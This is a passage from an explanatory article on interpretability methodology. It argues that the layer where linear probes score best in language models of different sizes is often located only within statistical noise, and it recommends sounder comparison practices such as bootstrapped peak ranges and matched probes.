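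Bogdan also moved the peaks without changing the model, by adding about 100 words of filler after the target text and probing the last word of the filler. Information about the target then became most readable in deeper layers, at around layer 35 in the 70B model's residual stream. A comparison between model sizes therefore has to keep the distance between the relevant words and the probed token the same.

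Scores for the attention outputs also zigzagged from one layer to the next. In the 70B model, changes at successive layers had a correlation of −0.33. Independent noise would give −0.5, because a layer that scores high by luck usually has lower-scoring neighbours on both sides, so the zigzag alone isn't evidence of coordination between layers. Better evidence is that the same layers tended to score high or low in different experiments, with an average correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.06 in the small model. Whether or not the zigzag is noise, the highest-scoring layer is a poor guide to where the information is located.

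### Sentiment gives both answers

The data from Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, can support either a stable peak or a large shift. They looked for positive and negative sentiment in movie reviews, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and 16, 28 and 32 layers. They combined six ways of reducing a text to one vector with twelve kinds of classifier. These are the relative depths of the best layers, first for the best combination and then for the last token alone, counting layers from 0:

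| Dataset | Vector | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Best combination | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| SST-2 | Last token | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| IMDb | Best combination | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| IMDb | Last token | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Best combination | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Last token | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The peak for the best combination seems to move from the middle of the 1B model to near the bottom of the larger ones, but the peak for the last token hardly moves on two of the three datasets.

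The apparent shift on SST-2 and IMDb depends on a few reviews. If the probes had classified those reviews differently, the best layers of the larger models would have been near the middle. On SST-2's 1,821 test reviews, a probe at layer 3 of the 8B model got 1,749 right (96.05%), and one at layer 14 got 1,748 right (95.99%). In the 3B model, the probe at layer 5 got three more reviews right than the one at layer 12. On IMDb, the early layers of the two larger models led by one or two reviews out of 7,000. On Rotten Tomatoes, layers 9 and 14 of the 8B model tied.

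The larger models' early layers match their middle ones on this task, which may not be true of the 1B model. Comparing scores at the same early depth in all three models, rather than the positions of their maxima, would show whether they differ. Ties between layers also matter in practice, because Di Palma and colleagues propose discarding all layers above the best one. If layers 3 and 14 are equally good, a system can stop at layer 3.

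Six emotions, including joy and fear, were often easiest to detect at layer 0 or 1 when the probe's input vector combined information from all tokens. With the last token alone, the best layers were 4 to 7 and accuracy was about 10 to 18 points lower. Words such as "happy" often reveal the emotion directly, so a probe given every token depends less on the later layers.

### Why peaks move by chance

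If a layer answers 90% of 500 test items correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. A one-point lead over another layer is only five items, and it can't locate a peak.

Both layers are tested on the same items, so their errors are related and the difference between them is more precise than this suggests. Its precision depends on how many items the two layers answer differently. If they disagree on 25 of the 500 items, with one layer right on 15 and the other on 10, the standard error of the difference is about √25 / 500, or one percentage point, the same as the lead. In the most favourable case, they disagree on only five items and the same layer is right on all five. Two equally good layers would still produce a split this one-sided one time in 16.

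Searching all the layers for the best one makes the problem worse. Harada and Hamada's plateau, for example, runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.0 of relative depth. If the best layer on such a plateau were random, the peaks of two models with identical curves would be 0.27 apart on average. A study could easily report that gap as an effect of model size.

More layers also give more chances of a high score by chance alone. If every layer had a true accuracy of 90% and independent errors with a standard error of 1.3 points, the best of 16 layers would be expected to score about 92.4%, and the best of 80 about 93.3%. The deeper model would seem almost a point better even though its layers were no more accurate. Neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but it always favours the deeper model.

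A related problem is that probes have more weights on wider models. A yes-or-no probe has 2,048 weights on the 1B Llama model and 4,096 on the 8B one. The extra weights may help most in early layers, where a property is only weakly encoded, and raise the score above a threshold. The property would then seem to emerge earlier even if the larger model processed it in the same way. With little training data, the extra weights could instead cause overfitting and lower the score.

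Developers also change more than size within a model family. Google trained Gemma 2 27B from scratch on 13 trillion tokens, but trained the 2B and 9B versions to match a larger model's predictions, on 2 and 8 trillion tokens. Manek's Gemma peak moves from 0.976 to 0.304 between the 9B and 27B versions, where the training method also changes, so the move may have nothing to do with the number of parameters.

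### What a sound comparison would report

To compare models soundly, researchers would use the same texts, token positions and kind of probe for every model, and publish the score at every layer. They could make the probes equal in size by reducing each hidden state to the same number of dimensions before training the probes. They could also add a control task and a baseline that uses only the words as input.

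The peak also needs a margin of error. One way to estimate it is to draw 500 items at random from the 500 test items, allowing repeats, and find the best layer for that sample. After 1,000 repetitions, the range containing 95% of the best layers shows how precisely the test locates the peak. On a plateau, this range might cover most of the network, in which case the depth where the plateau begins is more informative. Researchers should also retrain the probes with different random seeds, because resampling the test items doesn't account for random variation in training.

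Larger test sets would help. If two layers give different results on 5% of items, a one-point lead needs about 2,000 items to reach two standard errors. Choosing the best layer on one set of items and reporting its score on another would remove the advantage deeper models get from having more layers to choose from.

Researchers can plot probing results for models of several sizes against both relative depth and layer number. If the curves line up by relative depth, the processing spreads over more layers in deeper models, but if they line up by layer number, it takes a fixed number of layers.

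The Pythia family is well suited to this test because its developers trained every size on the same texts in the same order. Researchers can also use it to separate the effects of depth and width. The 1B and 1.4B models have hidden states of the same width but 16 and 24 layers respectively, and the 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers but differ in width.
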